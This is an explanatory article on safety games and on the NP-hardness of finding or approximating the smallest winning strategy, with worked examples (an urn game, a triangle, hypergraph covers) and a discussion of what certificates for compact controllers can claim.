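# Do hardness results for smallest winning strategies limit how compact certified AI controllers can be?

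## Safety games, controllers and what a certificate can claim

A safety game is a mathematical model of a controller that must keep a system safe whatever its environment does. Two players, the controller and the environment, move a token around a graph. The environment stands for everything the controller does not decide, such as faults, weather, users and other machines. The controller loses if the token ever reaches a position designated as bad. A winning strategy is a rule for choosing moves that keeps the token off the bad positions whatever the environment does, so it is in effect the program of a safe controller.

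When the whole graph is available, an algorithm can quickly find a winning strategy if one exists. Finding the smallest one is NP-hard, and Ehlers (2011), in *Small witnesses, accepting lassos and winning strategies in ω-automata and games*, proved that finding one within any constant factor of the smallest size is also NP-hard. These results may make it harder to build AI controllers that are both compact and certified, depending on what the certificate claims.

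### Arenas, plays and strategies

A game is played on a graph called its arena. *Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer, 2014) calls the controller A and the environment B, and this section does the same. An arena has a finite set of positions where A moves, a finite set where B moves, a set of permitted moves from one kind to the other, and an initial position. A play is the path the token takes from the initial position. It either goes on forever or stops at a dead end, where the player whose turn it is has no move and loses.

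The safety objective adds a set Bad of positions that A must avoid. A strategy for A is a rule that picks A's next move based on the play so far. It wins if every play that follows it stays out of Bad and never leaves A stuck. Ehlers defines safety games without the set Bad; A wins every infinite play and loses only by getting stuck. The two versions describe the same games, because one can redirect any bad position to a dead end for A.

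Geeraerts and colleagues list three uses for such games: building systems from temporal logic specifications, scheduling jobs on computers with several processors, and making timed automata deterministic. In all three, the arena is at least exponentially larger than the problem it comes from, and nobody writes it out in full. An explicit arena lists every position, while a succinct one is a formula, circuit or program that can generate them. The running times in this section are for explicit arenas, and an algorithm that is fast on an explicit arena can be impractically slow on a succinct one.

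Safety objectives can express that nothing bad ever happens. They cannot express that something good keeps happening, for instance that every request eventually gets an answer. For that there are other objectives, which Ehlers defines by looking at the positions of A that a play visits infinitely often:

- Büchi: the play visits at least one marked position infinitely often.
- Co-Büchi: the play visits the marked positions only finitely often.
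- Generalised Büchi: there are several marked sets, and the play visits each of them infinitely often.
- Parity: every position carries a number, and the largest number that the play meets infinitely often is even.
- Rabin: there is a list of pairs of sets (F, G), and for at least one pair the play eventually stays inside F and keeps returning to G.
- Streett: the opposite of Rabin, so that no pair on the list behaves in that way.
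- Muller: there is a list of sets, and the positions that the play visits infinitely often make up exactly one of them.

Together with safety, these are the omega-regular objectives, the conditions on infinite plays that a finite automaton can recognise. Safety is the simplest of them. Ehlers points out that every other type of game except Muller games includes safety games as a special case, so a proof that something is hard for safety games also applies to those types.

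### Finding the winning positions

To solve a safety game one works backwards from the bad positions and collects every position from which A is already lost. The collection starts as Bad itself and grows in rounds. A position where B moves joins if at least one of its moves leads into the collection, since B can simply take that move. A position where A moves joins only if all of its moves lead into the collection, since otherwise A could step aside. In symbols, with V_A and V_B for the positions of the two players:

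Attr₀ = Bad

Attrᵢ₊₁ = Attrᵢ ∪ {v in V_B : some successor of v is in Attrᵢ} ∪ {v in V_A : every successor of v is in Attrᵢ}

The rule also covers dead ends. A position where A has no moves joins the attractor because "every successor" holds trivially, but a position where B has no moves never joins. From any position in Attrᵢ, B can force a loss for A in at most i moves.

Each round adds at least one position or the process stops, so there can be no more rounds than positions. The final collection is the attractor of Bad, and the positions outside it form the winning region, Win. To avoid rescanning the whole arena in every round, an implementation can keep, for each position of A, a count of the moves that do not yet lead into the attractor. It lowers the count when one of those moves comes to lead there, and adds the position when the count reaches zero. It handles each move once, so the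 total time is proportional to the number of moves in the arena, which is the bound that *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) gives for solving safety games.

The same computation shows why A needs no memory. At any position outside the attractor, no move leads into the attractor if it is B's turn, and at least one move stays outside if it is A's turn, because otherwise the position would have been added to the attractor. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) states this as a general property of attractors. A can therefore fix, for each of its positions in Win, one move that stays in Win, and play it whenever the token arrives there. The token then never enters the attractor, which contains all the bad positions. From inside the attractor, A loses against good play by B however much A remembers. So if A has a winning strategy, it has one that depends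 only on the current position.

Büchi, co-Büchi and parity games can also be won without memory of the past, and so can Rabin games from the controller's side. With generalised Büchi, Streett and Muller objectives, the controller may need some memory.

*Permissive strategies*, by Bernet, Janin and Walukiewicz, allows a strategy to leave several moves open at once and compares strategies by the behaviour they permit. A safety game has a most permissive winning strategy, which allows any move that stays in Win and contains every other winning strategy. The paper shows that a game with such a strategy is essentially a safety game, and gives this as one reason why controller synthesis theory concentrates on safety.

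The difficulty of keeping controllers small starts with this freedom. A controller has to choose one of the open moves, and the attractor computation doesn't determine which. Suppose that at some position player A has two safe moves, one into a loop of three positions and the other into a corridor of a thousand. A controller that takes the second needs a move for every position in the corridor. But the loop isn't always the better choice. If other branches of the game force A into the corridor anyway, the controller must already handle those thousand positions, and sending this branch there as well adds no further positions.

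### The urn-filling game

Geeraerts and colleagues illustrate all this with a variant of Nim. Eight balls lie in a heap beside an empty urn. Two players, A and B, take turns moving one or two balls from the heap into the urn, starting with A. Whoever puts in the last ball loses.

A position consists of the number of balls in the urn and the player to move, so A4 means four balls with A to move. Two positions are bad for A. At B8 the heap is empty and it is B's turn, so A has just put in the last ball. At A7 one ball remains in the heap and A has to take it.

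The attractor computation starts from A7 and B8. The first round adds B5 and B6, because B can bring the urn to seven from either one. The second round adds A4, because A can move from there only to B5 or B6. The third round adds B2 and B3, from which B can reach A4. The fourth round adds nothing, because A can still move outside the set from each remaining A position: from A0 to B1, from A2 or A3 to B4, and from A5 or A6 to B7.

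That leaves A0, A2, A3, A5 and A6 as the winning positions where A moves, and B1, B4 and B7 as those where B moves. When A is to move, A wins unless the number of balls has remainder 1 when divided by 3, and when B is to move, A wins only if it does. A therefore leaves one, four and then seven balls in the urn, answering one ball from B with two and two balls with one.

| Balls in the urn, A to move | A puts in | Balls in the urn, B to move |
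|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 |

At B7 the real game has one move left, in which B must put in the last ball. Geeraerts and colleagues add three artificial moves to the arena, two of which take B from seven balls back to six or five, so that play can also continue forever. This doesn't change which positions are winning.

The table omits A4 and A7 because both are lost, and a controller that follows the table never reaches them. Five entries are therefore enough, and a later section shows how to shrink the table further by using similarities between positions. The urn game is unusually easy in that each of A's winning positions has exactly one safe move, so there is only one winning strategy and no smaller one to look for.

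### P, NP and coNP

Computer scientists measure the difficulty of a problem by how the time to solve it grows with the size of the input. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that some algorithm can answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. Exponential growth is much faster. For an input of size 100, the cube of the size is a million, while 2¹⁰⁰ has 31 digits. The question "Can A win this safety game?" is in P when the arena is explicit, because an algorithm can answer it by computing the attractor in polynomial time.

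The class NP contains the questions for which a yes answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Finding the proof may take far longer. Lance Fortnow's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of 300 people on Facebook who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed list of 300 names by looking up the 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying all the groups of that size.

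If a network has no group of 300 mutual friends, a list of names can't prove it, and nobody knows of any other kind of short proof that works for every network. The class coNP consists of questions whose "no" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. "Are there 300 mutual friends?" is in NP, and "Is every group of 300 missing at least one friendship?" is in coNP. Every question in P belongs to both classes, because the checker can work out the answer without being given a proof.

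A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP, so P would equal NP. A result such as "finding the smallest winning strategy is NP-hard" thus rules out a polynomial-time algorithm only if P and NP differ.

Whether P and NP differ was still an open question in early December 2026. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that it had been open for 55 years and that most computer scientists believe the two classes are different. On December 3 Fortnow called it the biggest open problem in mathematics now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and he does not expect a proof in his lifetime "by man or machine". In late November Anthropic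 and OpenAI each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic cousin of P ≠ NP, and the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), put his confidence in P ≠ NP at 96 per cent. A day later, after further AI results, he wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he felt a proof was "not far". Nobody has proved that NP and coNP differ either, because such a proof would also prove P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, one could answer every question in NP quickly, and swapping yes and no would answer every question in coNP as well, so NP and coNP would coincide.

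Even if P ≠ NP, an NP-hardness result concerns only the worst inputs, and Fortnow notes that solvers could still work well on the problems people care about. The result also doesn't show how much worse than polynomial the running time has to be. Many researchers used to assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that deciding whether a Boolean formula can be satisfied takes time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in 2026. The hardness results for small strategies do not depend on the hypothesis, but one should no longer read "NP-hard" as "takes exponential time". The refutation may change little in practice. Fortnow predicts, in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), that the new algorithm will never beat clause learning, an established method for solving such formulas.

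Ehlers considers hardness results for approximating the smallest winning strategy as important as those for finding it exactly, because small but not minimal strategies are usually good enough in practice. An algorithm approximates the smallest strategy within a factor b if it always finds a winning strategy at most b times as large. If b is 3 and the smallest strategy has size 100, for example, any winning strategy of size up to 300 is acceptable. Ehlers also gives a yes-or-no version. Given a size n, the algorithm must answer yes if there is a winning strategy of size at most n, and no if there is none of size at most b times n. Otherwise, it may give either answer. If this version is also NP-hard, then allowing a factor of b does not make the problem easy.

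### Three claims in one phrase

Calling a controller "certified compact" could mean that it is safe, that it has at most k states, or that no much smaller controller is safe. The hardness results bear on these three claims very differently, as the following sections show.

A safety certificate is the data that lets a checker confirm the first claim. On an explicit arena, the controller can serve as its own certificate. The checker deletes every move of A that the controller does not choose, then finds the positions the token can still reach. The controller is safe if none of these is a bad position or a dead end for A. With the urn table, play goes from 0 to 1, through 2 or 3 to 4, and then through 5 or 6 to 7, so the token can reach eight positions, none of them bad. If the controller has memory, the checker first combines the controller's states with the game's positions, then does the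 same. Ehlers shows that this takes time polynomial in the sizes of the game and the controller, and that a similar check works for all the other omega-regular objectives.

Checking the second claim requires choosing a measure of size and then counting. Size can mean the number of table entries, reachable positions or memory states, and the choice affects how hard the minimisation problem is. The urn controller has size five when measured by table entries, and confirming this requires no knowledge of other controllers.

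Together, the first two claims establish that the answer to "is there a safe controller of size at most k?" is yes, with the controller as proof. This is why the question belongs to NP. Checking the controller takes the same work no matter how much computing or luck went into finding it.

Only the third claim is about controllers that nobody has built. A minimality certificate is data that lets a checker confirm this claim, and the urn game has a short one. The game begins at A0. As long as A plays safely, B can bring the game to A2 or A3 with its first move and to A5 or A6 with its second. At each of these five positions, A has one safe move and one losing move. A table with fewer than five entries leaves A free to choose at one or more of them, where A could pick the losing move, so no such table guarantees a win.

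That argument is easy because A never has more than one safe move. When A has a choice, it affects which positions come up later, so a proof of minimality must somehow account for every combination of choices that might have led to a smaller controller. The statement "No safe controller has size at most k" is the negation of an NP question, so it is in coNP, like the Facebook user's task of showing that there is no group of 300.

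The third claim is also independent of the first two. A controller can be safe and have a thousand states even if ten states would have been enough. Somebody who has to fit a controller into a small chip or read through it line by line may need only the first two claims. The third matters to somebody who wants to know whether the tool made the controller much larger than necessary. That suspicion is reasonable, since Ehlers cites work by Bloem and colleagues in which circuits produced from synthesis games were usually huge compared with hand-made ones for the same specifications.

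## Why the smallest winning strategy cannot be approximated within any constant factor

Suppose a machine can have hundreds of different faults, and each can be fixed by any of a few recovery procedures, all of them many steps long. The controller must contain every procedure it uses, so it stays small if the same few procedures handle many faults. Finding a safe controller is easy, because any suitable procedure will do for each fault. Finding the smallest one means finding the fewest procedures that together handle every fault, which is NP-hard. Ehlers turned this covering problem into a safety game, and so proved that approximating the smallest winning strategy within any constant factor is NP-hard.

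### A first result from software testing

The idea of using a covering problem goes back to a study of software testing, *The Complexity of Coverage* by Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Majumdar (2008). They model a test as a game in which a tester tries to drive a program through as many different parts of its behaviour as possible, while the program may react in ways that avoid them. Every position has labels, and the tester's score is the number of different labels on the positions visited. For the other player, the safety question is whether they can keep the play within a set of positions that have at most m different labels in total. Chatterjee and colleagues call this the minimal safety game problem and show that it is NP-complete.

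The proof uses vertex covers. A vertex cover of a graph is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge, and deciding whether a graph has a cover of at most m vertices is NP-complete. In the game, the tester names an edge, the other player chooses one of its two ends, and play returns to the start. The position reached by choosing a vertex is labelled with that vertex, and all other positions share one extra label. The other player can therefore keep the play to at most m + 1 labels exactly when the graph has a cover of at most m vertices.

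This argument works when a strategy's size is the number of labels it uses, but not when it is the number of positions play can reach. Each edge has its own copies of its two ends, so two edges that share a vertex still lead to different positions. The number of reachable positions is therefore the same for all of the second player's strategies. A proof for this measure has to let different edges lead to the same position.

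Ehlers also credits the 2008 paper with showing that there is no polynomial-time approximation scheme for finding small positional strategies in safety games. Such a scheme is a family of polynomial-time algorithms, one for every margin of error. One might find a strategy within 10 per cent of the smallest size, and another within 1 per cent. If no scheme exists, there are some margins that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee, but there could still be one that always comes within a factor of two, which would be good enough for many purposes.

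In 2011 Ehlers showed that, for every whole number b, it is NP-hard to approximate the size of the smallest arena-based winning strategy in a safety game within a factor of b (Theorem 11). An arena-based strategy uses the current position to choose each move. Its size is the number of player A's positions that play can reach under it. If the strategy has memory, a position counts once for each memory state in which play reaches it.

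### Covers for larger edges

Ehlers uses hypergraphs, whose edges can contain more than two vertices, to prove this for large b. Ordinary graphs are not enough because a simple algorithm always finds a vertex cover at most twice as large as the smallest. In a k-uniform hypergraph, every hyperedge contains exactly k vertices, and a cover must contain at least one vertex from each hyperedge. In the faulty machine example, the hyperedges are the faults and the vertices are the recovery procedures, with k suitable procedures for each fault.

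The simple algorithm also works for hypergraphs. It keeps picking hyperedges that share no vertex with those already picked, until none are left, and then takes all k vertices of each hyperedge it picked. Every other hyperedge shares a vertex with a picked one, so these vertices form a cover. If the algorithm picked 20 hyperedges, it took 20k vertices, while any cover needs at least 20, one for each picked hyperedge. Its cover is therefore at most k times as large as the smallest, so ruling out a factor b requires hyperedges with more than b vertices.

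Dinur, Guruswami and colleagues proved in *A New Multilayered PCP and the Hardness of Hypergraph Vertex Cover* that no polynomial-time algorithm can do much better unless P = NP. For every k ≥ 3 and every ε > 0, approximating the smallest cover within a factor of k − 1 − ε is NP-hard. Their result is slightly stronger than this. With k = 11, for example, it is NP-hard to distinguish hypergraphs in which slightly more than a tenth of the vertices form a cover from hypergraphs in which every cover needs almost all the vertices.

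The proof starts from the PCP theorem, the basis of most results on hardness of approximation. Dinur and colleagues use a version about systems of constraints that each link two variables. It says that it is NP-hard to tell a system whose constraints can all be satisfied at once from one in which no assignment satisfies more than a tiny fraction of them. They turn such a system into a hypergraph by replacing each variable with a block of weighted vertices, one for each subset of the variable's possible values. If some assignment satisfies all the constraints, the vertices whose subsets leave out the assigned value form a cover. They choose the weights so that this cover has only about 1/(k − 1) of the total weight. If no assignment satisfies more than a tiny fraction of the constraints, every cover needs nearly all the weight. They then remove the weights by making more copies of the heavier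 vertices.

Earlier constructions of this kind could not prove hardness beyond a factor of k/2. Their constraints linked two types of variables, and every hyperedge contained vertices of both types, so all the vertices of one type formed a cover with at most half the weight, whether or not the constraints had a solution. Dinur and colleagues remove this low-weight cover by using many types of variables, with constraints between every pair of types.

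In September 2026, *Improved Multilayered PCPs and Hypergraph Vertex Cover* (Karthik C.S. and Minzer, 2026) raised the hardness factor to k − ε for every k ≥ 4, which is the best possible because the simple algorithm achieves k. For k = 3, the paper proves a factor of 1 + √2 − ε, or about 2.41. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro found the proofs in interactive sessions with the researchers and later derived the results again in a single attempt. For ordinary graphs, the best known hardness factor is still √2 − ε.

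### The game

Ehlers starts from a k-uniform hypergraph with vertices V and hyperedges E, and builds a safety game in which play goes as follows:

1. A makes an opening move, the only one available.
2. B names a hyperedge.
3. A picks one of the k vertices in that hyperedge.
4. The token travels down a long path that belongs to the chosen vertex. The path has |E| + 1 positions where A moves, and neither player has any choice along the way.
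5. At the end of the path the token enters a loop of two positions and stays there forever.

Ehlers calls the long paths "slides". The game has no bad positions, and A has a move whenever it is A's turn, so every strategy for A wins and the game is trivial to solve. Ehlers and Moldovan (2012), in *Sparse Positional Strategies for Safety Games*, recommend treating solving a game and minimising a strategy as separate tasks, and only the second remains in this game.

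A's only real decision is which vertex to pick for each hyperedge. The vertices that A picks for at least one hyperedge form a cover, since every hyperedge contains the vertex picked for it. Conversely, given any cover, A can answer each hyperedge with a vertex from the cover. If a strategy uses j different vertices, A's reachable positions are the starting position, one position for each hyperedge, j slides with |E| + 1 positions each, and one position in the final loop. That makes

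size = (1 + |E|)·j + |E| + 2.

The hypergraph fixes everything in this formula except j. A smallest winning strategy therefore uses a smallest cover, and finding either one gives the other. Memory doesn't help A, because play visits each position outside the final loop at most once.

The game has |E| + 2 + |V|·(|E| + 1) positions for A and 2 + |V|·(|E| + 1) for B, so a computer can construct it from the hypergraph in polynomial time. A hypergraph with 1,000 vertices and 10,000 hyperedges gives a game of about 20 million positions.

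### A triangle as an example

The smallest useful example is a triangle with vertices x, y and z and edges xy, yz and xz. As an ordinary graph, it has k = 2, which is too small for the theorem, but it shows how the counting works. Covering all three edges takes two vertices, and any two will do.

Suppose A answers xy and xz with x, and yz with y. Then A uses two vertices and needs two slides of four positions each. If A instead answers xy with x, yz with y and xz with z, it needs all three slides.

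| A's reachable positions | Using x and y | Using x, y and z |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| Edges that B can name | 3 | 3 |
| Slides | 8 | 12 |
| Final loop | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 13 | 17 |

A has two possible answers to each of the three edges, which makes eight strategies. Six of them use two vertices and have size 13. In the other two, A answers each edge with a different vertex, and the size is 17. A has no reason to prefer x to z from the edge xz alone, because the better answer depends on which slides A already needs for the other edges.

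In the triangle, the larger cover is 50 per cent larger than the smaller one, but the larger strategy is only 31 per cent larger, because every strategy must include the same five positions. Without the slides, the gap between these percentages could be far greater. Suppose a hypergraph has 100 vertices and 10,000 hyperedges, and its smallest cover has 10 vertices. If each slide had a single position, a strategy that used the smallest cover would have size 10,012, and one that used all 100 vertices would have size 10,102. The second strategy would be less than one per cent larger, even though its cover is ten times as large. With slides of 10,001 positions, the sizes become 110,012 and 1,010,102, a ratio of about 9.2. Each additional vertex now adds about as many positions as all the hyperedges together, so a cover much larger than necessary also makes the strategy much larger than necessary.

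### From small strategies to small covers

Suppose that somebody had a polynomial-time algorithm that always finds a strategy at most b times as large as the smallest. Ehlers shows that it would also find small covers. He takes hyperedges with k = b + 4 vertices, builds the game, runs the algorithm on it and reads off the vertices that the resulting strategy uses. Call their number j, and let j* be the size of the smallest cover. The algorithm's guarantee says that

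(|E| + 1)·j + |E| + 2 ≤ b·((|E| + 1)·j* + |E| + 2).

Dividing both sides by |E| + 1 and rearranging gives

j ≤ b·j* + (b − 1)·(1 + 1/(|E| + 1)).

The last term is less than 2b. If the smallest cover has at least b vertices, 2b is at most 2j*, so j is less than (b + 2)·j*. If it has fewer than b vertices, a computer can find it without the algorithm by trying all sets of fewer than b vertices. There are only polynomially many of these sets because b is fixed.

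Either way, the result would be a polynomial-time method that finds a cover within a factor of b + 2, which is k − 2. Dinur and colleagues proved that finding a cover within any factor below k − 1 is NP-hard, so the method can exist only if P = NP. For example, when b = 2, the hyperedges have six vertices, and finding a cover within any factor below five is NP-hard. An algorithm that always found a strategy at most twice the smallest size would give covers less than four times the smallest size. The same argument works for every b, which proves the theorem.

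The choice of k = b + 4 is larger than necessary. The additional 2 in b + 2 comes from the positions that all strategies share, and it shrinks towards zero if one first checks for small covers by trying them all. Hyperedges of 12 vertices are then enough to rule out a factor of 10, compared with Ehlers's 14, and the result of Karthik C.S. and Minzer lowers this to 11. The hard games can therefore be slightly simpler, but the theorem is no stronger, since it already covers every constant.

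The theorem still holds for games in which the controller, A, never has more than two moves to choose from. One can replace A's choice among k vertices with a series of two-way choices: take the first vertex or move on, take the second or move on, and so on. This adds fewer than k positions for each hyperedge, a small number compared with the size of the slides once the smallest cover is large enough.

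### Factors that grow with the game

In 2012, Ehlers and Moldovan wrote that the known hardness results for positional strategies ruled out only constant-factor approximations. Building the same kind of game from harder covering problems gives a stronger result.

If hyperedges can have any number of vertices, finding the smallest cover is the same as the Set Cover problem. *On the Approximability of Parameterized Minimum Monotone Satisfying Assignment* (Guruswami, Lin et al., 2026) cites a proof that approximating this problem within (1 − o(1))·ln n is NP-hard, where n is the number of hyperedges and o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. Ehlers's game also works for such hypergraphs if the slides are long enough, for example |E|² positions. The ratio between the sizes of two strategies is then almost the same as the ratio between the sizes of their covers. So the factor that is NP-hard to achieve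 grows in proportion to the logarithm of the size of the game.

A second round of choices makes the factor even larger. Guruswami and colleagues study circuits of AND and OR gates, where the task is to make the output true with as few true inputs as possible. In one type, the output is an AND of several clauses, each clause is an OR of several terms, and each term is an AND of some inputs. They do not discuss games, but such a circuit translates quite directly into one. B picks a clause, A picks a term in that clause, B picks an input in that term, and the token goes down that input's slide. Once A has chosen a term for each clause, B can reach the slide of every input in those terms, and setting exactly these inputs to true makes the output true. When the slides are long, a small strategy therefore corresponds to an assignment with few true inputs.

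For these circuits, Guruswami and colleagues report a hardness factor of 2 to the power (log n)^(1−o(1)), which goes back to Dinur and Safra. This factor grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed positive power of n, such as n^0.01. Since the game is only polynomially larger than the circuit, the smallest winning strategy in a safety game is just as hard to approximate. The problem is therefore harder than the theorem about constant factors shows, at least for the worst games.

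### Why the problem is in NP

These results all show that finding small strategies is at least as hard as the problems in NP. Ehlers also shows that it is no harder, because a winning strategy of size at most n is itself proof that one exists, provided that it is short enough to write down and quick to check.

The strategy is short enough because, in a safety game, A never needs a strategy with more entries than A has positions. If n is larger than the number of A's positions, the question is just whether A can win. Otherwise, the strategy is a table with at most n entries.

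To check a strategy, one builds the product of the strategy and the arena. For a table without memory, this just means deleting every move of A that the table does not choose. The construction has more to do if the strategy is a finite-state machine that sees only B's actions, which is known as a stand-alone strategy. Such a machine has a set of states Q, an output L(q) for each state q, and a rule δ(q, a) that gives its next state after B's action a. The positions of the product are pairs (q, v) of a machine state and a game position, and the moves are as follows:

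- When it is A's turn, the only move from (q, v) is the machine's output L(q). It leads to (q, v′), where v′ is the position that L(q) leads to from v. If that action isn't available at v, the pair is a dead end for A.
- When it is B's turn, every action a that is available at v remains a move. It leads to (δ(q, a), v′), where v′ is the position that a leads to from v.

Only B still has choices in the product. The strategy wins exactly when no path from the initial pair leads to a bad position or a dead end for A, and a graph search can check this. The product has at most |Q| times as many positions as the game, so the search takes polynomial time. If the strategy uses both memory and the current position, A's move depends on v as well as q, but the check is otherwise the same.

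A machine with three states can play the triangle game. Its resting state outputs A's only available move at the start, on the slides and in the final loop. When B names xy or xz, the machine goes to a state that outputs x, and when B names yz, it goes to a state that outputs y. It returns to the resting state after B's next action. The triangle game has 31 positions, 17 for A and 14 for B, so its product with the machine has 93 pairs. Only 23 of these can come up in play, and 13 of them are A's, the same 13 as in the smaller of the two strategies in the table. The machine wins because none of them is a dead end.

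Ehlers's proof covers both kinds of strategy. It also covers all the other omega-regular objectives, with some conditions on how the size bound is written. Together with Theorem 11, the proof shows that deciding whether a safety game has an arena-based winning strategy of a given size is NP-complete. Geeraerts and colleagues proved the same for partial strategies, which fix A's moves only where the choice matters.

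## How the result depends on what is counted

Theorem 11 is about a controller with an opponent, and it measures a strategy by the positions that play can reach. Without the opponent, a computer can find the smallest strategy exactly for most objectives. With another measure of size, the problem can become much harder, or so easy that nothing is left to minimise. Ehlers gives an overview of the results for all omega-regular objectives, which comes down to this:

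| Objective | Arena-based, one player | Arena-based, two players | Stand-alone, one or two players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, Büchi, co-Büchi, parity | exact solution in polynomial time | no constant factor | no polynomial factor |
| Rabin | exact solution in polynomial time | no strictly increasing function | no polynomial factor |
| Generalised Büchi, Streett | no constant factor | no constant factor | no polynomial factor |
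| Muller | no factor below 321/320 | no constant factor | no polynomial factor |

Every entry that begins with "no" describes a guarantee that no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve unless P = NP. "No polynomial factor" is much stronger than "no constant factor". It means that if the smallest strategy has n states, finding one with at most n² states is NP-hard, even though that limit allows 400 states where 20 are enough. Finding one with at most n¹⁰ states is also NP-hard.

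### Games without an opponent

In a one-player game the environment never has more than one action, so only A makes choices. A memoryless strategy then produces a single path, which eventually returns to a position it has already visited and repeats from there. Ehlers calls this shape a lasso. Its size is the length of the loop plus the length of the path leading to it.

For safety and Büchi objectives, a shortest-path search finds the shortest lasso. *Short Witnesses and Accepting Lassos in ω-automata* (Ehlers, 2010) extends this to Rabin objectives, which include parity and co-Büchi. The algorithm takes one Rabin pair (F, G) at a time. For each position q in F, it finds the shortest lasso that starts at q, stays inside F and keeps returning to G. It then adds an artificial goal to the graph, connects each q to the goal by an edge whose length equals that of q's lasso, and finds the shortest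 path from the initial position to the goal. The shortest of these paths over all pairs gives the shortest lasso.

This is easy because A has to prepare for only one future. If B could name only the edge xy in the triangle game, A would need one slide, and either vertex would work.

The covering problem returns when the objective itself includes several tasks. Any hypergraph can be turned into a game whose positions are its vertices, with a move from every position to every other. The game has a generalised Büchi objective whose marked sets are the hyperedges, so the play must visit each hyperedge infinitely often. This requirement replaces B's choice of a hyperedge in the game for Theorem 11. The positions on A's loop form a cover, and any cover gives a loop of the same length. The lasso is at most one step longer than the loop, so the shortest lasso is as hard to approximate as the smallest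 cover.

With a Muller objective, the loop must visit exactly the positions in one of the listed sets. For a given set, A chooses only their order, which makes the task a travelling salesman problem in which the distance from one city to another may differ from the distance back. Ehlers shows that getting within 0.3 per cent of the shortest lasso is NP-hard. A known algorithm for the travelling salesman problem comes within a factor of log₂ k for a set of k positions.

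### Why Rabin games look worst

The two-player entry for Rabin games is the most extreme in the table, but its hardness has little to do with size. Deciding who wins a Rabin game is already NP-hard, and any algorithm that estimates the size of the smallest winning strategy must also determine whether a winning strategy exists.

Suppose an algorithm could approximate the smallest size within some strictly increasing function g, such as g(n) = 2^(2ⁿ). We could then run it on a Rabin game with n positions for A to check whether A has a winning strategy of size n. If A can win, A can do so without memory, so such a strategy exists and the algorithm must return yes. If A can't win, there is no winning strategy of size g(n) or any other size, so it must return no. The algorithm therefore decides who wins, and a faster-growing g would not make this easier.

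In a safety game it is easy to find out who wins, so the difficulty comes entirely from the demand for a small strategy.

### Why stand-alone machines are harder to minimise

A stand-alone strategy is a machine whose only input is the environment's actions. In a one-player game these carry no information, so the machine outputs a sequence u once and then repeats a sequence v forever. Ehlers calls such an output a witness. Its size is the combined length of u and v, which is also the number of states the machine needs.

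A witness can be shorter than a lasso because it doesn't keep track of positions. In the talk *Short Accepting Lassos & Witnesses in ω-automata*, Ehlers (2010) describes a controller that merges two conveyor belts and can leave both waiting forever. A lasso that demonstrates this fault has size 3, while the witness has size 1 because it repeats a single step in which both belts request access and neither gets it.

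To show that short witnesses are hard to find, Ehlers turns a Boolean formula into a one-player safety game. Let the formula have m variables and n clauses, each of which needs at least one true literal (a variable or its negation). The player writes the symbols 0, 1 and #, and the game consists of a long row of blocks:

1. In each block, the player writes m digits, one for the value of each variable, and then #.
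2. Each block tests one clause. If the digits don't make the clause true, the player has no move at the # and loses.
3. The first p blocks all test the first clause, the next p blocks the second clause, and so on.
4. After the last block, the player can write anything forever.

Winning is easy, since the player can write different values in each block and only has to satisfy one clause at a time. A short witness has to repeat the same values. If some assignment satisfies the whole formula, the player can keep writing it, followed by #, which takes m + 1 states. In Ehlers's example, (v₁ or v₂ or not v₃) and (not v₁ or v₂) and (not v₂ or v₃), repeating the four symbols 011# is enough.

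If no assignment satisfies the formula, every witness has more than p·(m + 1) letters. If u and v together had at most that many, the player would write all of v while still in the blocks for the first clause. Since v is no longer than the p blocks for any one clause, the player would also go through all of v in the blocks for each later clause. Every assignment in v would therefore satisfy every clause, which is impossible.

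With 10 variables, 40 clauses and p = 1,000, the smallest machine has at most 11 states if the formula is satisfiable and more than 11,000 if it isn't. Since p can be any polynomial in m, the gap can exceed any polynomial. An algorithm that approximated the smallest machine within a polynomial factor could therefore decide whether a formula is satisfiable, an NP-hard problem. One-player games are a special case of two-player games, so the hardness result also applies to controllers with an opponent.

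If a strategy's size is the number of positions it can reach, the same game is trivial because all winning strategies are the same size. Each one passes through all 40,000 blocks, with 11 positions in each, and ends in one final position, for a total of 440,001. A table needs a separate entry for each position, even if the player does the same thing in every block. A machine can reuse the same 11 states in every block if one assignment works in all of them, but it is hard to find out whether such an assignment exists.

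Machines can be smaller in practice too. For an elevator controller, Ehlers and Moldovan found a machine with 13 states, while the smallest positional strategy reaches 201 positions. Part of this gap comes from how inputs are counted. The environment has eight possible inputs, and the positional count includes a separate position for each, while the machine handles all eight within one state. Ehlers and Moldovan also describe an extended version of the game in which a machine with n states corresponds to a strategy with 8n + 1 positions. By that count the machine has size 105, about half of 201. Conversely, any positional strategy with n positions gives a machine with at most n + 1 states, so the smallest machine is never much larger than the smallest positional strategy.

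### An algorithm with an exponential guarantee

Ehlers also describes a polynomial-time algorithm that approximates the smallest strategy within an exponential function. One first picks a number c greater than 1. If the smallest winning strategy has size n, the algorithm finds one of size at most cⁿ. It has three steps:

1. Build some winning strategy, for example by deleting A's moves one by one and restoring any move without which A would lose. Call the size of the result N.
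2. List all positional strategies of size up to log_c N, rounded up, and check whether each one wins.
3. Return the smallest winning strategy from this list, or the strategy from the first step if the list contains none.

If the size n of the smallest strategy is at most log_c N, the second step finds that strategy. Otherwise cⁿ is greater than N, so the strategy from the first step meets the guarantee.

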